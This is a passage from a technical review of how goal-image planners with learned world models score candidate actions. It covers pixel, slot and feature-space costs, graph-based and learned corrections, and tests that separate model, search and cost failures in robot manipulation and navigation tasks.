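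The researchers scored the slots with FG-ARI, which measures how well the encoder puts different objects into different slots, and mBO, which measures how closely the slots' masks overlap the true objects. They computed both over whole videos, so an encoder also lost points if its slots switched objects partway through.

On Push-T, planning success correlated strongly with slot quality (0.96 for FG-ARI and 0.94 for mBO), and the gains levelled off once the slots were good. But training also improves other properties of an encoder, such as how precisely its slots record position, so the correlation does not prove that better object separation caused all of the improvement.

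A comparison with VideoSAUR, the encoder used in Causal-JEPA, suggests that separating objects cleanly into slots helps but is not essential. VideoSAUR divided the picture into patchy regions that did not follow object outlines, split single objects between slots, and mixed their features with the background. Planning with these slots still succeeded 74.7% of the time, compared with 84.7% for SlotContrast. This may be because the cost adds up all the slots, so moving the block changes the total even if its features are spread over several of them. Part of SlotContrast's lead may also come from its newer image features.

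The researchers then tested two features of Causal-JEPA: hiding slots during training and giving the model readings of the robot's position. The table shows success on Push-T, averaged over three random seeds.

| Encoder | Position readings | No slots hidden | One hidden | Two hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlotContrast | Yes | 85.3% | 82.7% | 82.7% |
| SlotContrast | No | 84.7% | 72.0% | 34.0% |
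| VideoSAUR | Yes | 73.3% | 85.3% | 83.3% |
| VideoSAUR | No | 74.7% | 52.0% | 49.3% |

Nam and colleagues hid slots so that the model would learn how objects interact. Hiding slots helped only when the encoder was weak and the model had position readings, and Nazirjonov and colleagues suspect that the model then relied on those readings instead of learning the interactions.

In the second task, OGBench-Cube, a simulated arm had to move a small cube. Success levelled off early in the encoder's training. The researchers explain that the quality scores cover the whole scene, so the large, easily segmented arm dominates them and the cube contributes little. The scores therefore share a pixel cost's bias towards large objects.

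SlotContrast used three slots for this scene: one for the cube, one for the background, and one for the arm and its shadow together. Sharing a slot may do little harm here, since it gives the arm and shadow one term in the cost instead of two. But if a block shared a slot with its shadow, a change in lighting could alter the block's vector even if the block didn't move.

The planning cost gives all three slots equal weight, but a trial succeeds if the cube ends within 4 cm of its goal, wherever the arm is. Two of the three terms therefore measure things that don't count toward success, and the planner may again lower its cost by copying the arm's pose. The planner succeeded in 72.7% of trials, compared with 48% for random actions. The researchers did not test a cost that used only the cube's slot, so the effect of the other two is unknown.

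Finally, the researchers changed the appearance of the scenes after training. On Push-T, the SlotContrast planner coped best with new object colours, and the success rate of DINO-WM, which compares patches instead of objects, fell only moderately. LeWM, which describes the whole scene with one vector and learns its own image features, failed badly. The researchers attribute the first two planners' robustness mainly to their pretrained image features. All three planners failed when objects changed shape, because shape affects how objects move when pushed.

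### Weighing position, shape and colour

Even with perfect segmentation, the weights on different kinds of error can decide which block wins. Return to the two separate goal squares, (2, 4) and (8, 4), and multiply the squared difference in width by a weight w. Suppose the search has found three candidates for the first move:

| Candidate | Cost | w = 0.1 | w = 1 | w = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square of the right width, four columns out of place | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
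| Block six columns wide, centred on a goal square | 4w | 0.4 | 4 | 20 |
| Large block over both squares | 9 + 36w | 12.6 | 45 | 189 |

With a weight of 0.1, the large covering block has a lower cost than the misplaced square. With a weight of 1, the square has a lower cost than the covering block but a higher cost than the six-column block. With a weight of 5, the square has the lowest cost of the three. An exact copy of a goal square would have a cost of 0 with any weight, but a search over continuous positions rarely finds one.

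The right weight for a property such as width depends on the task. Width matters a great deal if another block has to rest on top, but hardly at all if the robot only has to mark a spot. Janner and colleagues' planner used a green cuboid instead of a green cube. We would expect this mistake if the learned vector gave shape too little weight, although a prediction error could also have caused it.

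Weights also affect the matching. Suppose the goal squares have brightness values of 0.6 and 1.0, and the planner swaps their positions. If brightness has a weight of 1, the lowest-cost matching pairs the squares by position and adds 0.16 for each wrong shade, for a total of 0.32. If both squares were on the correct sides but one was a single column out of place, the cost would be 1, so the planner would prefer the swap.

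### Goals that concern relations

Some tasks specify how objects should relate to one another, not where each should be. Suppose the task is to put a fork to the right of a plate, and the goal image shows the plate at column 5 and the fork at column 8. If the cost is the sum of each object's squared distance from its goal position, shifting both objects five columns to the right of those positions preserves the arrangement but costs 25 + 25 = 50. Keeping the plate at column 5 and putting the fork to its left, at column 2, costs only 36, so the wrong arrangement gets the lower cost. A cost based on the distance from plate to fork would avoid this mistake, but the designer would have to know that this relation was the goal.

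Janner and colleagues tested their planner on a task in which the goal image showed a single block floating in the air. The planner could use any other blocks to support it and had to plan several drops at once. A cost that matched whole scenes and penalised extra objects would have treated every supporting block as an error.

### Piles, cloth and other materials

A pile of rice or a crumpled towel has no useful list of objects to match. Suh and Tedrake (2020), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Linear Models for Visual Foresight*, studied a robot that pushes diced carrots into a target region on a cutting board. They argue that describing each object separately does not always simplify a problem, because pieces in a pile hide one another and are hard to count, and sand or water could require millions of particles.

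Their cost works directly on the image. After removing the background, they calculate

V = Σᵢ dᵢyᵢ / Σᵢ yᵢ

where yᵢ is the brightness of pixel i and dᵢ is its distance from the target region. If half the carrot pixels are inside the region and the other half are 10 pixels away, the cost is 5. Unlike a squared pixel difference, this cost keeps falling as distant carrots get closer. It also does not require any particular carrot to end up in any particular place.

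Greedy planning works well with this cost because, as long as some carrots remain outside the region, the robot can usually push one closer. The researchers excluded regions that the pusher could not physically fill, such as ones that were too narrow.

A linear model predicted the image after each push, calculating every new pixel as a weighted sum of the old pixels. Its average prediction error was 1.86, compared with 2.06 and 2.54 for two neural networks. In simulation, the planner gathered the carrots when it used the linear model, one of the networks, or a model that treated each carrot pixel as a particle. With the other network, it often chose pushes that moved nothing and then repeated them.

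Suh and Tedrake found that the networks sometimes predicted that carrots would disappear. Such errors can mislead the planner because the cost averages over the remaining carrot pixels, so it falls if the farthest ones vanish. On a real cutting board, the linear and particle models worked, but the network that had succeeded in simulation failed. These were small networks from 2020, so we can infer little about current models from their failures. All the planners used the same kind of cost, so the experiment shows that an image-level cost can work for piles but does not test whether it beats an object-level one.

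*Dynamic-Resolution Model Learning for Object Pile Manipulation* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) represents a pile as a set of sample points, called particles. A depth camera records the visible surface, and the system picks points on it that are as far apart as possible. A particle does not have to correspond to a single grain, so the system does not need to identify individual grains.

At each step, a network chooses how many particles to use. A few are enough when the pieces are scattered, because the robot only has to find the outliers and push them inwards. More help when the pile is almost in place or the target shape is complicated. Too many slow the planner down, and with 75 or 100 particles it was unlikely to find a good plan in the time allowed. In simulation, choosing the number at each step almost always did better than any fixed number. The real robot gathered almonds, granola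 and sweets, and arranged carrots and almonds into the letters J, T and U.

More recent work also represents ropes and cloth as points. *ParticleFormer* (2025) models ropes, grains and cloth, including tasks in which a robot gathers grains by moving the cloth beneath them. In *PhysCoRe* (2026), a robot arm shapes a rope and folds a towel, and the paper measures the result by the Chamfer distance between the final points and the goal points. This is the average distance from each point in one set to its nearest neighbour in the other, taken in both directions.

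The Chamfer distance measures in both directions, which helps with the averaging problem from the previous section. With goal points at columns 2 and 8, a single point at column 5 has an average distance of 3 in each direction, or 6 in total. A single point at column 2, which is a correct position, has a lower total of 3, from average distances of 3 and 0. But the Chamfer distance does not measure how much material is in each place. If the goal has 50 grains at each of two spots, a scene with 90 at one and 10 at the other has a distance of 0.

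For these materials, prediction may be a bigger problem than the cost function. *DDP-WM* (2026) reports that world models sometimes predict separate grains as a continuous "gel" or "cloud". *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* (2026) lists towels, bags and grains as still difficult for learned world models, because small errors in predicted contact or shape grow over time.

### When a pixel cost is good enough

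An ordinary pixel cost can also work well for manipulating cloth. In *VisuoSpatial Foresight for Multi-Step, Multi-Task Fabric Manipulation* (Hoque, Seita and colleagues, 2020), the planner compared the final predicted image with the goal image in colour and depth. In simulation, it smoothed crumpled cloth until the cloth covered about 90% of the target area, close to the result of a network trained specifically to imitate a good smoothing method.

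The same planner folded the cloth in 18 of 20 simulated trials. It succeeded in 10 when the cost used only colour and in none when the cost used only depth. On a harder task with two folds, it succeeded in 8 of 20 trials. In many of the failures, the robot narrowly missed a corner that the model had predicted it would grasp, so the cost did not cause those failures.

*A Control-Centric Benchmark for Video Prediction* (Tian, Finn and Wu, 2023) also used a pixel cost alone for 100 simulated tasks in which a robot had to push a cube, cylinder or sphere. In one comparison, the planner succeeded in 80% of them with the best learned model. Adding a classifier trained to recognise success improved planning on a second set of tasks, such as pressing buttons and opening drawers.

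These successes and the earlier failures suggest several conditions under which a pixel cost is good enough, but few experiments have tested any of them separately.

**The objects should overlap their goals at the start, or be easy to move into overlap.** Otherwise the pixel cost is flat. The cloth in Hoque and colleagues' work initially covered between 41% and 78% of the target area on average, depending on the difficulty level, so most small improvements changed the cost. In simulation, final coverage was only about three percentage points lower from the hardest starting positions than from the easiest.

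**No large object should be able to stand in for several small ones.** With a single cloth, the planner has nothing to substitute. In the tower task, it could choose a new block for every drop, so it could use one large block to cover the area of several small ones. Spieler and colleagues found lower success when comparing masks, which is weak evidence for this condition.

**The lighting and camera should stay the same.** Hoque and colleagues varied both between simulated trials but kept them fixed within each one. A uniform change in brightness after the goal photograph is taken affects some costs more than others, so it can change the planner's choice. In the example of two squares and a gap, the covering block's cost is 8 lower than the correct square's. If every pixel in the scene becomes 0.2 darker than in the goal image, the difference grows to 17.6. If every pixel becomes 0.2 brighter,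 the correct square's cost is lower by 1.6.

**The planner should look far enough ahead to complete the task.** Folding the cloth took at least three actions, and Hoque and colleagues' planner looked five ahead. Tian and colleagues' planner looked ten ahead, and they took their goal images from recorded attempts so that the robot could reach a matching scene in time. Greedy planning was enough for the carrots only because almost every useful push lowered the cost.

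**The robot should be absent or masked, or its pose in the goal image should fit the task.** The masking experiments in *Know Thyself* are the strongest evidence for this condition, although the original arm in that study usually pushed objects successfully without a mask. The arm may also have been less of a problem for Tian and colleagues because their goal images came from real attempts, and so showed it in a pose it could reach while doing the task. According to You and colleagues, latent world models compare learned features instead of pixels because large objects such as the arm dominate a pixel comparison.

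## Does measuring distance in a learned feature space solve the problem?

Most recent goal-image planners use a latent distance, which compares the features of the predicted outcome and the goal instead of their pixels. An encoder can filter out visual noise that would add to a pixel cost. But a small distance between two feature vectors usually means that the scenes look alike, while the planner needs a measure of how many steps separate them.

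### Three planners that compare features

Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *DINO-WM*, used the DINOv2 encoder, which had already learned general visual features from a large collection of photographs. They left it unchanged and trained only the world model, which predicts the features of each image patch. If ẑ is the predicted description of the final scene and z_g is the description of the goal image, the cost is

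C = ‖ẑ − z_g‖²

A feature-space cost works like the pixel cost but compares learned features instead of colours. A planner using this cost succeeded in 90% of 50 trials on Push-T. Two earlier world models that learn their own image features, DreamerV3 and IRIS, reached 30% and 32%.

Much of the success depended on keeping the patches separate. With a network from the same family that summarises the whole image in one vector, success on Push-T fell to 44%. The change affected both the predictions and the cost, so the comparison does not show which it harmed more.

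*V-JEPA 2* applies the method to real robot arms. Its planning version, V-JEPA 2-AC, combines a frozen video encoder with a world model trained on 62 hours of robot recordings. Its cost function sums absolute rather than squared differences between features. The researchers tested it in two laboratories that did not appear in the recordings. With the intermediate goal images described earlier, the arm picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and a box in 65%. Octo, a model trained to imitate demonstrations, succeeded in 15% of trials with the cup and 10% with the box.

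The paper also plots the cost of many possible movements in a simple reaching task. The correct movement was about 10 cm long, but the cost was lowest for a movement of about 5 cm in the same direction. An error like this does little harm if the robot replans after every step, because the next movement covers more of the remaining distance.

*LeWorldModel* (LeWM; Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) trains an encoder and a world model together, using only recordings of the tasks, instead of starting with a pretrained encoder. If the only aim were to predict the next features accurately, the encoder could give every image the same features. Prediction would then be trivial, and every plan would have a cost of zero. To prevent this failure, called collapse, LeWM adds a second training term that pushes the features towards a bell-shaped distribution in every direction.

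LeWM represents a whole image with 192 numbers and uses the same squared distance as DINO-WM. It plans in under a second, 48 times faster than DINO-WM. In the published figures that You and colleagues reproduce, it succeeded in 96% of trials on Push-T but only 87% on TwoRoom, the simplest of its four tasks.

None of these tests lets the planner put one large object in place of several small ones, so they do not show whether feature distances prevent the covering failure. Feature distances may not prevent it in DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2-AC, because their costs add up differences over all the patches of an image, so a large object still contributes to more terms than a small one. Slot-based costs avoid this by giving each object one term.

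### How two scenes can look alike and be far apart

Suppose an agent has to walk along a corridor to its goal, and the encoder describes each of its positions with two numbers. Equal steps along the corridor give these nine points:

(0, 0), (0, 1), (0, 2), (0, 3), (1, 3), (2, 3), (2, 2), (2, 1), (2, 0)

The points form an upside-down U that starts at the goal, so the far end of the corridor curves back towards the goal in feature space.

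| Steps from the goal | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared feature distance | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 10 | 13 | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Distance along the curve | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

An agent eight steps away has the same cost as one two steps away. If the farther agent walks towards the goal, its cost rises from 4 to 13 before it falls. A planner has to look at least seven steps ahead to find an outcome with a lower cost than standing still. With a shorter horizon, the agent stays where it is, even if the planner's predictions are perfect.

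The encoder maps each position to its own point, so no information is lost here. The straight-line distance misleads the planner because it is measured across the gap in the U, where no point corresponds to a real position.

### False minima in the two-room task

You et al. found this pattern in LeWM's features in October 2026. They placed the agent, a dot, at 1,882 positions in TwoRoom, the doorway task described earlier. They then encoded the picture of each position and measured its feature distance from the goal. These were true pictures of the scene, so prediction errors could not affect the result.

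They then compared the cost of each position with the length of the shortest walkable path to the goal. A rank correlation of 1 means that both measures order the positions identically, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. For one example goal, the correlation was 0.91 among positions within 12 pixels of the goal, but −0.17 over the whole map. The dot counts as arrived within 16 pixels of the goal, so for this goal the cost was reliable only where the task was already complete.

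Farther away, the cost had false minima, places that were nowhere near the goal but had a lower cost than their surroundings. In every failed trial, the agent got stuck in one region. In three failures examined closely, it stopped between 83 and 109 pixels from the goal by the shortest path. Two of the three stopping places were among the 5% of positions on the map with the lowest cost.

A pixel cost would fail differently in this task because it would be flat wherever the dot did not overlap its goal position, giving the planner no guidance there. The feature distance does give guidance far from the goal, but some of that guidance leads the agent into a corner.

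The usual test uses nearby goals, which hides much of the problem. Maes and colleagues took each goal image from 25 steps later in the same recording. Using the ordinary cost function, You and colleagues measured 91% success on TwoRoom at that distance, but only 27% with goals 75 steps away. On Push-T, success fell from 91% at 25 steps to 13% at 100.

### A cost that follows chains of examples

You and colleagues replaced the straight-line distance with one that stays close to real examples. They kept the encoder, the world model and the search as they were. The new cost works as follows:

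1. Before any planning, the system encodes 5,000 randomly chosen training images. Each becomes a point in a graph.
2. It joins two points if each is among the other's 15 nearest neighbours. The length of the link is the ordinary distance between them. If the graph is in separate pieces, the system adds the shortest links that connect them.
3. It computes the shortest route along the links between every pair of points and stores the lengths in a table.
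4. When it receives a goal image, it finds the four points nearest to the goal's features.
5. For each candidate plan, it finds the four points nearest to the predicted outcome. It then looks up the shortest complete route from the outcome to the goal.

For a predicted outcome q and a goal g, the cost is

C(q, g) = min (‖q − vᵢ‖ + Dᵢⱼ + ‖vⱼ − g‖)

where vᵢ is one of the four points near the outcome, vⱼ is one of the four near the goal, and Dᵢⱼ is the stored length of the route between them. The minimum covers all 16 combinations. If the outcome and the goal are already within each other's neighbourhood, the system uses the ordinary distance, which is reliable at that range.

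For the corridor example, the last row of the table shows the cost measured along a graph that joins only neighbouring points. Every step towards the goal lowers this cost by one, so even a greedy planner reaches the goal.

The next table shows the results for the most distant goals. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to reach a given pose, and in Cube, a robot arm has to move a block. The last two columns show results with the true simulator in place of the world model.

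| Task | Steps to goal | Ordinary distance | Graph cost | Ordinary distance, exact predictions | Graph cost, exact predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 75 | 27% | 95% | 19% | 100% |
| Reacher | 100 | 81% | 100% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Cube | 100 | 35% | 51% | 38% | 74% |
| Push-T | 100 | 13% | 28% | 13% | 36% |

The results with the learned model come from 300 pairs of starts and goals, with three planning runs for each. The simulator is much slower, so its results come from one run on each of 100 pairs. Even so, the gap between 19% and 100% on TwoRoom leaves little doubt that the cost caused most of the failures there. A wider search with the ordinary cost barely helped. The graph cost added at most 7% to the time for each plan.

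The improvement could also come from keeping the planner near the training examples. A planner can exploit a learned model by finding actions whose predicted outcome looks good only because the prediction is wrong. Such outcomes may lie far from any training example, and the graph cost penalises them because it includes the distance to the nearest points. An experiment tested this explanation by keeping those distances but replacing the route along the graph with a straight line between the same two points. On the most distant TwoRoom goals, this version succeeded 41% of the time. Staying near the training examples therefore helped a little, but following the graph accounted for most of the gain.

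Using the simulator also slightly lowered the ordinary cost's success rate on TwoRoom, even though the simulator's predictions are exact. With goals 25 steps away, the planner failed on 16 of 100 pairs with the simulator but solved 11 of those 16 with the learned model. In all 11, the planner using the simulator stopped beside the doorway, where moving on towards the goal would have raised the true cost before lowering it. You and colleagues suggest that the learned model sometimes underestimated the cost of the right move, which offset the flaw in the cost function.

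### Where the graph goes wrong

No training image shows the dot inside the wall, so if the graph has enough points, each point's nearest neighbours lie on its own side of the wall and the shortest route goes through the doorway. With too few points or too many neighbours, a link can cross the wall. In the corridor example, a link of length 2 between the two ends of the U would reduce the cost of the farthest position from 8 to 2. The next position towards the goal would cost 3, so the agent would again stay where it was.

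This happened in one of the graphs that You and colleagues built for a retrained version of LeWM, where two links crossed the wall. The planner solved 16% of the 33 trials whose routes used those links and 96% of the other 67. Halving the number of points in another graph created one such link, and success on distant goals dropped from 96% to 73%. The number of points and neighbours made little difference on the other tasks, except that the smallest graph did somewhat worse on some of them. Bad links may be hard to spot when a designer can't draw a map of the task, as one can for two rooms.

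The graph cost helped much less on Cube and Push-T, where the agent has to touch something. Even with exact predictions, it failed on about a quarter of the distant Cube goals and almost two thirds of the distant Push-T goals. You et al. give the example of a gripper a few millimetres from a cube, which looks almost the same as one holding the cube but can't lift it. If the encoder places the two scenes close together, the graph joins them with a short link, and the cost rates the grasp as nearly complete.

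Contact also makes some changes easier to make than to undo. A tower can be knocked over with one push but takes many careful movements to rebuild. The graph's links have the same length in both directions, so they cannot represent this difference.

Finally, the researchers drew all their starts and goals from recordings also used to train LeWM, although they left those recordings out of the graph. They did not test goals unlike anything in the training data, and the graph might have no points near such goals.

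### Learning a cost from the planner's own attempts

Mylonas and Spyropoulos also left the encoder (I-JEPA, another pretrained image network) and the world model unchanged, but they trained a small network to correct the cost. In November 2026 they tested this approach on DotWall, which resembles TwoRoom, and on PointMaze, a U-shaped maze. Maps of the feature distance showed that, as in LeWM, the cost was useful near the goal but often favoured a position just across the wall from it. Maps made with DINOv2 had similar errors, so the problem is not limited to one encoder.

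The correcting network, called an adapter, transforms the features of both the predicted outcome and the goal before the planner compares them. At first it changes nothing. The researchers then train it in stages:

1. The planner attempts the task from starting positions close to the goal, where the ordinary cost usually works.
2. The adapter learns from the order of the images in each successful attempt. A later image should have a lower cost than an earlier one, because the agent was on its way to the goal.
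3. The planner uses the improved cost to start from farther away, and the process repeats until the starting positions cover the whole area.

For an earlier image e and a later image l, the training penalty is

max(0, m + c(l) − c(e))

where c is the adapted cost and m is a margin. If the earlier image costs 5, the later one costs 4.5 and the margin is 1, the penalty is 0.5. It disappears once the later image is cheaper by at least the margin. The researchers remove loops from the recorded paths, since an agent that wanders off and comes back has made no progress. They also use failed attempts, which they rank by how close the agent came to the routes of successful ones.

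In 50 trials on each task, the adapter raised success from 54% to 98% in DotWall and from 82% to 96% in PointMaze. The gains came mainly where the route was indirect. In DotWall, success rose from 6 to 24 of 25 trials when the goal was in the other room. With the adapter, the planner solved 22 DotWall trials that it had failed with the ordinary cost, and it failed none that it had solved before. The PointMaze gain is only seven additional successes, so its size is less certain. Each set of 50 trials also used only ten different goals, though the researchers had not trained the adapter on any of them.

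The researchers then moved the wall and the doorway without retraining the adapter. They compared pairs of positions and checked whether the one with the shorter path to the goal also had the lower cost. The ordinary cost got 72% of pairs right and the adapted cost 86%. For positions across the wall from the goal, where the planner most needed help, the ordinary cost did no better than chance, at 49%, while the adapted cost got 77% right. They made only maps for these new layouts, so they did not measure how often the planner would succeed in them.

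This method never uses the true length of the path, which a designer could compute for a maze but not for a task such as arranging scattered blocks. It needs a signal that the agent has succeeded and a way to start attempts near each goal. In DotWall, the planner made 6,121 attempts to train the adapter for an agent with only two coordinates. A scene with several movable blocks has many more possible starting positions, and Mylonas and Spyropoulos warn that covering them could become impractical.

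### Retraining the encoder

Another solution is to change the features themselves so that the ordinary distance becomes a good cost. Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning*, trained an encoder to turn real sequences of movement into straighter lines. For three consecutive images, they take the step from the first feature vector to the second and the step from the second to the third. The training penalty is

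1 − cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two steps. It is 0 if the path continues straight on and 1 if it turns through a right angle. In the corridor example, each of the two corners would incur a penalty of 1. If training straightened the U into a line, an agent eight steps away would have a squared distance of 64, and every step towards the goal would lower it.

Across two mazes, a simple wall task and Push-T, straightening raised success by 20–60% when the agent carried out a whole plan without replanning, and by 20–30% when it replanned. Maps of one maze showed that, after straightening, distance in the feature space matched the number of steps to the goal.

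These planners improve one plan by following the gradient of the cost, and Wang and colleagues prove that straightening makes this easier in a simplified case. They assume that each new feature vector is Az + Ba, where z is the current vector, a is the action, and A and B are fixed matrices. If A differs from the identity matrix by at most ε, the condition number of the planning problem over K steps is at most

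κ(B)² · ((1 + ε)/(1 − ε))^(2(K − 1))

The condition number compares the cost's steepest and shallowest directions. When it is large, the cost forms a long, narrow valley, and following the gradient is slow. Over five steps, the second factor is about 5.0 for ε = 0.1 and 1.2 for ε = 0.01. The proof covers only how quickly the planner finds the lowest cost. The evidence that the cost counts the steps to the goal comes from the maps and the success rates.

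The benefit does not seem to depend on gradient planning. *Control-Geometry Straightening for Sampling-Based Latent Planning* (2026) adds the same penalty to LeWM and reports better planning, with clearer gains on Cube and TwoRoom. However, geometry limits which routes can be straightened. If an agent can pass an obstacle on either side, both routes have the same endpoints, and only one straight line joins two points, so the encoder cannot straighten both routes and still keep them apart.

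Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models*, trained the encoder to make distance reflect the number of steps directly. They use a value function, which estimates how much cost an agent will still incur before it reaches its goal. Here the agent pays 1 for every step on which it has not arrived. The encoder learns features for which

V(s, g) = −‖E(s) − E(g)‖

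where E(s) and E(g) are the features of the current state and the goal. Training compares this value with −1 plus the discounted value of the next state in a recording. It gives more weight to errors where the estimate is too pessimistic, so the encoder learns mainly from the quickest routes in the data.

The researchers also tried a quasi-distance, which can be longer in one direction than in the other. The table shows success rates over 200 trials on each version of a wall task and 80 trials in mazes.

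| How the encoder learned | Wall, short movements | Wall, longer movements | Mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next features | 55% | 89% | 54% |
| Value function, ordinary distance | 63% | 94% | 49% |
| Value function, quasi-distance | 71% | 96% | 63% |
| Value function, quasi-distance, plus prediction | 61% | 85% | 43% |

The quasi-distance did best on all three tasks, although its lead over ordinary training in the mazes is only about seven trials and could be due to chance. Training the encoder to produce features that are both easy to predict and good at measuring progress made planning worse, so the two goals may partly conflict.

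Destrade and colleagues expect the learned values to be least accurate for distant goals, where the ordinary cost most needs replacing. The recordings contain few examples of any particular distant pair, and discounting shrinks the differences between them. With a discount of 0.95 per step, the first step away from the goal changes the value by 1, but the step from 50 to 51 changes it by only 0.08, a difference that a small error in the features can hide.

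### Planning towards a nearer goal

A planner can also keep its cost function and aim for a closer goal first. In the corridor example, take the midpoint, (1, 3), as the first goal. As the planner moves from the far end to the midpoint, its squared distances to the midpoint are 10, 5, 2, 1 and 0. From there to the final goal, its squared distances to that goal are 10, 9, 4, 1 and 0. Both sequences fall at every step, so a greedy planner can complete each half, although it could not take even the first step when aiming directly for the final goal.

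The intermediate images in *V-JEPA 2* serve this purpose. The paper notes that without them, picking up an object and placing it elsewhere would require planning over a long horizon, with the difficulties described earlier. But a person had to choose and supply the images for every task.

In hierarchical planning, a second model proposes intermediate goals. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026), a review of the field, describes how a high-level plan in feature space can guide a detailed one, so that neither has to cover many steps. The difficulty is then choosing the intermediate goals. If the high-level planner chooses them by their feature distance from the final goal, it can pick a spot on the wrong side of the wall for the same reason as before.

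### Is the representation at fault, or the way the planner uses it?

Researchers disagree about why feature distances fail. Wang et al. argue that pretrained encoders keep details irrelevant to planning and bend the paths between states, and that planners need better representations. You et al. reply that much of the failure lies "in how the planner reads it". Singh takes a similar view.

The evidence from TwoRoom supports You and colleagues. They mapped LeWM's features onto two dimensions using several standard methods. Methods that rely on each point's nearest neighbours recovered the layout of the rooms, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.92 between distances on the map and distances in the rooms. Methods that rely on straight-line distances or a flat projection folded the rooms over themselves and reached only 0.32 and 0.52. The features therefore contained the agent's position, but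 the straight-line distance between them was a poor measure of how far apart two positions were.

Maes and colleagues first suggest that LeWM's result on TwoRoom was weak because the training term that prevents collapse is poorly suited to such a simple task and leaves the features less structured. But in an appendix they show that a linear formula can recover the agent's position from LeWM's features as accurately as from those of PLDM, a similar system that planned better. They conclude that the cause must be the world model or the planning procedure. The world model is unlikely to be the cause, because exact predictions did not help in the simulator test.

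Knowing the agent's position is still not enough. Even with a perfectly recovered position, a cost based on straight-line distance to the goal would also favour a spot just across the wall. The planner also needs information about the route, which You et al. get from 5,000 other examples, Mylonas and Spyropoulos from the order of events in successful attempts, and the retrained encoders from recorded sequences. The two sides disagree less than they first appear to, because all these methods add information about which states lead to which. They differ over whether to store it in the encoder or in the cost.

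The evidence that the features themselves fall short is better for robot arms. In *Supervise What Decides Success*, Hara and Suzuki (2026) studied a cube-stacking task in which the arm's hand must end within 2 cm of its goal. They fitted a linear formula to estimate the hand's position from the features. Its typical error was 3.2 cm for LeWM and between 2.1 and 4.0 cm for three pretrained encoders. If the features cannot distinguish a hand within the tolerance from one just outside it, changing how distance is measured between them will not help.

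A linear formula can miss information that is present in a more complicated form. When Maes and colleagues estimated the agent's position in TwoRoom from DINO-WM's features, a linear formula had a mean squared error of 0.488, while a small neural network's error was close to zero. The errors that Hara and Suzuki found may therefore overstate how much information the features lack, although an ordinary distance cannot use information in this more complicated form either.

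Hara and Suzuki then trained LeWM with an additional penalty for errors in the quantities that decide success. Penalizing errors in the hand's position reduced the typical error from 3.2 cm to 0.14 cm. Supervising only the hand did not improve success on the stacking task, but supervising both the hand and the cube raised it from 30% to 35% over 2,000 trials. Success on Cube and Push-T rose by 3 to 4 points. In a test with a frozen V-JEPA 2 encoder, the estimates became more accurate but success fell.

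These improvements are real but small, so imprecise positions can explain only some of the failures. The goals were all 25 steps away, and the researchers excluded mazes and walls, so their results concern precision near the goal and do not contradict the findings about distant goals in TwoRoom. Tasks with contact may have both faults. The graph cost from You et al. nearly doubled success on distant Cube goals when predictions were exact, but they suspect that some of the remaining failures occur because the features represent a near miss as close to a successful grasp.

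## How can one tell a bad objective from a bad model?

Researchers can trace a planner's failure to the model, the search or the cost function by replacing one component at a time and by checking the cost function on real scenes without any planning. Most single results leave two explanations open, so finding the cause usually takes several tests.

### Replacing the model, then the cost

The usual first step is to replace the model with an oracle simulator while keeping the cost and the search the same. If success rises to nearly 100%, the model caused the failures; if it barely changes, the cost or the search did. The pixel-cost failures in the tower experiment and in *Know Thyself* persisted with exact predictions, as did most of the TwoRoom failures that You et al. studied.

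Giving a planner exact predictions cannot separate a bad cost from a bad search, and researchers have read similar results in opposite ways. *IMWM* (Gao, Han et al., 2026) gave LeWM's planner exact predictions, and success fell from 87.7% to 85.5% on TwoRoom but rose from 66.2% to 76.8% on Cube. *IMWM* attributed the remaining failures to the search. In 86 of 87 failed TwoRoom trials and 127 of 139 failed Cube trials, none of the logged candidates would have reached the goal. When a batch contained successful candidates, they made up about 93–95% of it, and the cost almost always ranked one of them first.

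However, the cost also affects where the cross-entropy method samples next. If nine out of ten candidates in a batch succeed, the search has probably already narrowed, which suggests that the logs come from a late stage. By then, a misleading cost could have steered every candidate away from the goal. When You and colleagues combined exact predictions with their graph cost, the same search solved every TwoRoom trial, so it could find good actions there once the cost favoured them.

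Their experiment is an example of the second test, which replaces the cost and keeps the model. A large rise in success suggests that the old cost was at fault. If success doesn't change, the old cost may still be at fault, because the new one may be just as bad. Success can also rise because the new cost happens to keep the planner away from states where the model predicts badly, so the result is most convincing when it also holds with exact predictions.

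### Measuring the cost without planning

A designer can also map the cost over many real states, as You et al. did for TwoRoom. Neither the model nor the search affects this map, so a low-cost region far from the goal must be a flaw in the cost.

If a task has too many variables to map, the designer can instead correlate the cost with the true number of steps to the goal. A rank correlation near 1 over the whole range means the cost can guide the planner from anywhere. If the correlation is high only near the goal, the planner will need nearby goals. Recordings from a real robot give only an upper limit on the number of steps, since the robot may not have taken the shortest route.

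Min and colleagues used correlations to test the model and the cost together. They ran 300 candidate action sequences from each of 64 starting states in the simulator and measured how far each real outcome was from the goal. They then computed LeWM's cost for each candidate twice, once from the predicted outcome and once from the real one.

On Reacher, the rank correlation between cost and true error was 0.464 with predicted outcomes and 0.975 with real ones. The cost ranked real outcomes almost perfectly, so the model was at fault. On Push-T, the correlation rose from 0.193 with predicted outcomes to 0.631 with real ones, which suggests that both the model and the cost were at fault. On Cube, the correlation was close to zero with both predicted and real outcomes, so better predictions alone could not have helped the planner rank those candidates. The cost was also uninformative on Cube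 with four other types of world model.

Measurements of this kind can predict how well a planner will do. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) estimates a "plannable range" before the planner controls anything. It predicted a success rate of at least 95% if the range was positive and at most 30% if it was zero, which was correct for seven of eight additional tasks. The range is meant for comparing systems that share a cost, so it cannot show which of two costs is better.

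### Searching harder

If the search is at fault, more candidates or more rounds should raise the success rate. If the rate barely changes, as it did for You and colleagues, the cost function or the model is the more likely cause.

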